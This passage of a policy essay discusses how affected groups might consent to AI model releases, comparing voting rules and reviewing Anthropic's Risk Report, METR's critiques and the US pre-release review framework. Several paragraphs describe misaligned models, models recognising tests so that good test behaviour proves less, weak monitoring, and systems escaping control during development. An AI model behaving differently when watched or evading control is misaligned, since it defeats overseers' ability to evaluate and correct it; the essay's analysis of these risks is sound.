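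Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This fits the intuition that translators should have more say over an automatic translator than people who will use it once on holiday. Applying the principle requires someone to measure the stakes, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

### One refusal among many

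Suppose that governments did recognise a fixed number of affected groups, such as unions, patient organisations and Indigenous peoples, and required all of them to agree before a release. If each group agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n agree is

pⁿ

If every affected group must consent, a model that nearly everyone finds acceptable would usually not be released. Suppose each group decides independently and has a 95% chance of agreeing. All of them would agree about 36% of the time with 20 groups (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and about 8% of the time with 50. For 50 groups to all agree nine times out of ten, each would have to be 99.8% likely to agree.

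Real groups read the same news and consult the same experts, so they tend to agree or refuse together. This raises the chance that all 20 consent above the 36% expected if they decided independently, though never above 95%. Bargaining lowers that chance. Once 19 groups have signed, the twentieth knows that the launch depends on it and can demand far more than it stands to lose. Economists call this the hold-out problem. A German works council cannot exploit its position to the same extent, because management can take the dispute to the conciliation board.

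A majority rule removes the hold-out problem. The table compares three rules for 20 independent groups, first for a model that each group is very likely to accept and then for a more controversial one.

| Rule | Chance of approval if each group agrees with 95% probability | If each agrees with 60% probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 must agree | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| At least 14 must agree | Over 99.9% | 25% |
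| At least 11 must agree | Over 99.9% | 76% |

The 14-group rule lets through the widely accepted model and usually stops the controversial one, but like any majority rule, it can sacrifice a minority. Suppose a model benefits each of 19 groups by 1 unit and harms the last group by 30. The groups would approve it by 19 to 1, despite a net loss of 11. If votes were weighted by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest, the last group's 30 would outweigh the others' 19 and the model would be rejected.

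If the last group stood to lose only 2, the weighted vote would approve the model and leave that group worse off. Under unanimity, the other 19 groups could pay it a little more than 2 to agree, and everyone would gain, but it might demand 15. A weighted vote with compulsory compensation would avoid both the uncompensated loss and the excessive demand, provided that someone neutral estimated the loss.

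The EU's governments already use a weighted rule for most laws, which need the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This rule protects both small states and large populations, but it depends on undisputed membership and a reliable headcount, which the groups affected by a model lack.

### Could the consent be informed?

Even with a perfect voting rule, voters would still need information about what they were agreeing to. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed evidence about its models' dangers, so its reports are a fair test of what a group could hope to learn before deciding whether to consent.

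Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophe, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to part of it. The three are misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical or biological weapons. A translators' association would find little about translators' jobs in those three subjects. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Among the limitations the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case good behaviour in a test would prove less. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

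In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the part on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and less because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk in future.

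This review was relatively lightweight, and the three reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Examples omitted from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A group that studied only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

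METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a consent rule had depended on that threshold, the public would have had to rely on it even though neither Anthropic nor METR could place it with certainty.

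Giving evaluators more access does not solve the problem for outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It wanted to withhold information that could speed up rival developers, which is a legitimate concern if speed is part of the danger. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues more generally that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgement, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

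People can sometimes consent to an unknown risk, as volunteers in the first trial of a drug do when they know that the doctors are unsure of the risks. But they volunteer as individuals, and they can leave the trial. The public could at most agree to a rule about uncertainty, such as one that bars a developer from releasing a model unless independent reviewers find the evidence adequate. Under that rule, METR's agreement that the risk was probably low would not have been enough.

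Secrecy is easier to deal with. German works council members may see trade secrets because the law forbids them from disclosing what they learn. Elected representatives, or experts they appoint, could read a developer's full evidence under the same restriction and publish their conclusion without the details. METR already does part of this work, but the public did not choose it, and its access depends on the developer's cooperation.

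### The American framework

The United States has set up a voluntary review of AI models before release, but affected groups have no part in it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 30 days before launch. The order gives the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed a licence without a statute authorizing it.

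According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

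The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary system of approval in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, which seldom agrees with the foundation, likewise considers it voluntary in name only. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

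The administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read it but most open-source developers have not, and that a coalition of left and right wants it published. Conner points out that even which models it covers is still unclear.

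Officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a published test on cyberattacks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. That does not justify hiding which models need review, who decides, how long it takes and what happens after a bad result. San Diego's police had to disclose at least that much about their cameras. The people affected by an American release do not even have a right to this information. The June ban also affected customers abroad, who lost a product on the orders of officials they could not vote out.

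### Safety review at release, consent at each use

Under a two-level design, experts would review the most capable models before release for dangers that nobody can opt out of, such as help with weapons. Affected groups would then decide on each use that concerns them. A rough version of this already applies in a German call centre. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, though they don't need approval before release, and the works council has a say when the employer introduces an AI product.

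The main advantage of letting each group decide about its own use is that a refusal affects only the group that refuses. If 50 groups decide separately and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, about 47 or 48 of them will use the model. If all 50 had to agree to a single release, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would refuse and nobody could use it. Each group also has a specific use to consider, because the deployer knows what it wants the model for by the time it asks.

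The design handles some cases much better than others.

| Case | Safety review at release | Consent at each use |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre wants to rank agents | Unlikely to help, since nobody has planned the use yet | Works where the staff have a works council |
| Criminals want help with a biological weapon | Can prevent it | No help, because criminals do not ask |
| Someone removes the safeguards from published weights | The last chance to prevent it | No help |
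| Freelance translators lose their customers | Outside a review of safety | No help, because they share no employer |
| A developer uses a dangerous model internally | Too late if the review starts at release | Covers only the developer's own staff, if anyone |

The last case may be the most serious. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use. A review held only at public release would not address the danger from internal use, so the review should start before a developer gives a powerful model wide access to its own systems. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) likewise describes regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than judging one model at its public release.

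The levels also need to share information. A works council should receive the reviewers' findings in plain language. If, for example, 30 works councils refuse a product because the underlying model treats regional accents unfairly, the reviewers should review the model again. Updates would need to go through the same process at both levels.

The translators need a share of the gains or protection against the losses, as Hansson's criterion requires. Only a legislature can provide these, through taxes, retraining or social insurance, so neither gate is the right instrument for them.

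That leaves a gap in consent where people have the least choice. The call-centre agents can refuse a ranking, but nobody asks them whether they accept the risk of an engineered virus. Parliament could narrow the gap by publicly setting the acceptable level of risk and the standard of evidence, with advice from a citizens' panel. The experts would then apply those rules to each model. Voters would have a say over the rules, though not over each release, and developers would know in advance what they had to prove.

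Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence would still object that asking for consent at each use comes too late for a system that might escape control during development. They are right about this, because later consent can correct a bad decision only if people can still switch the system off. For superintelligence, both the safety review and the public decision would therefore have to come before a developer starts building it.
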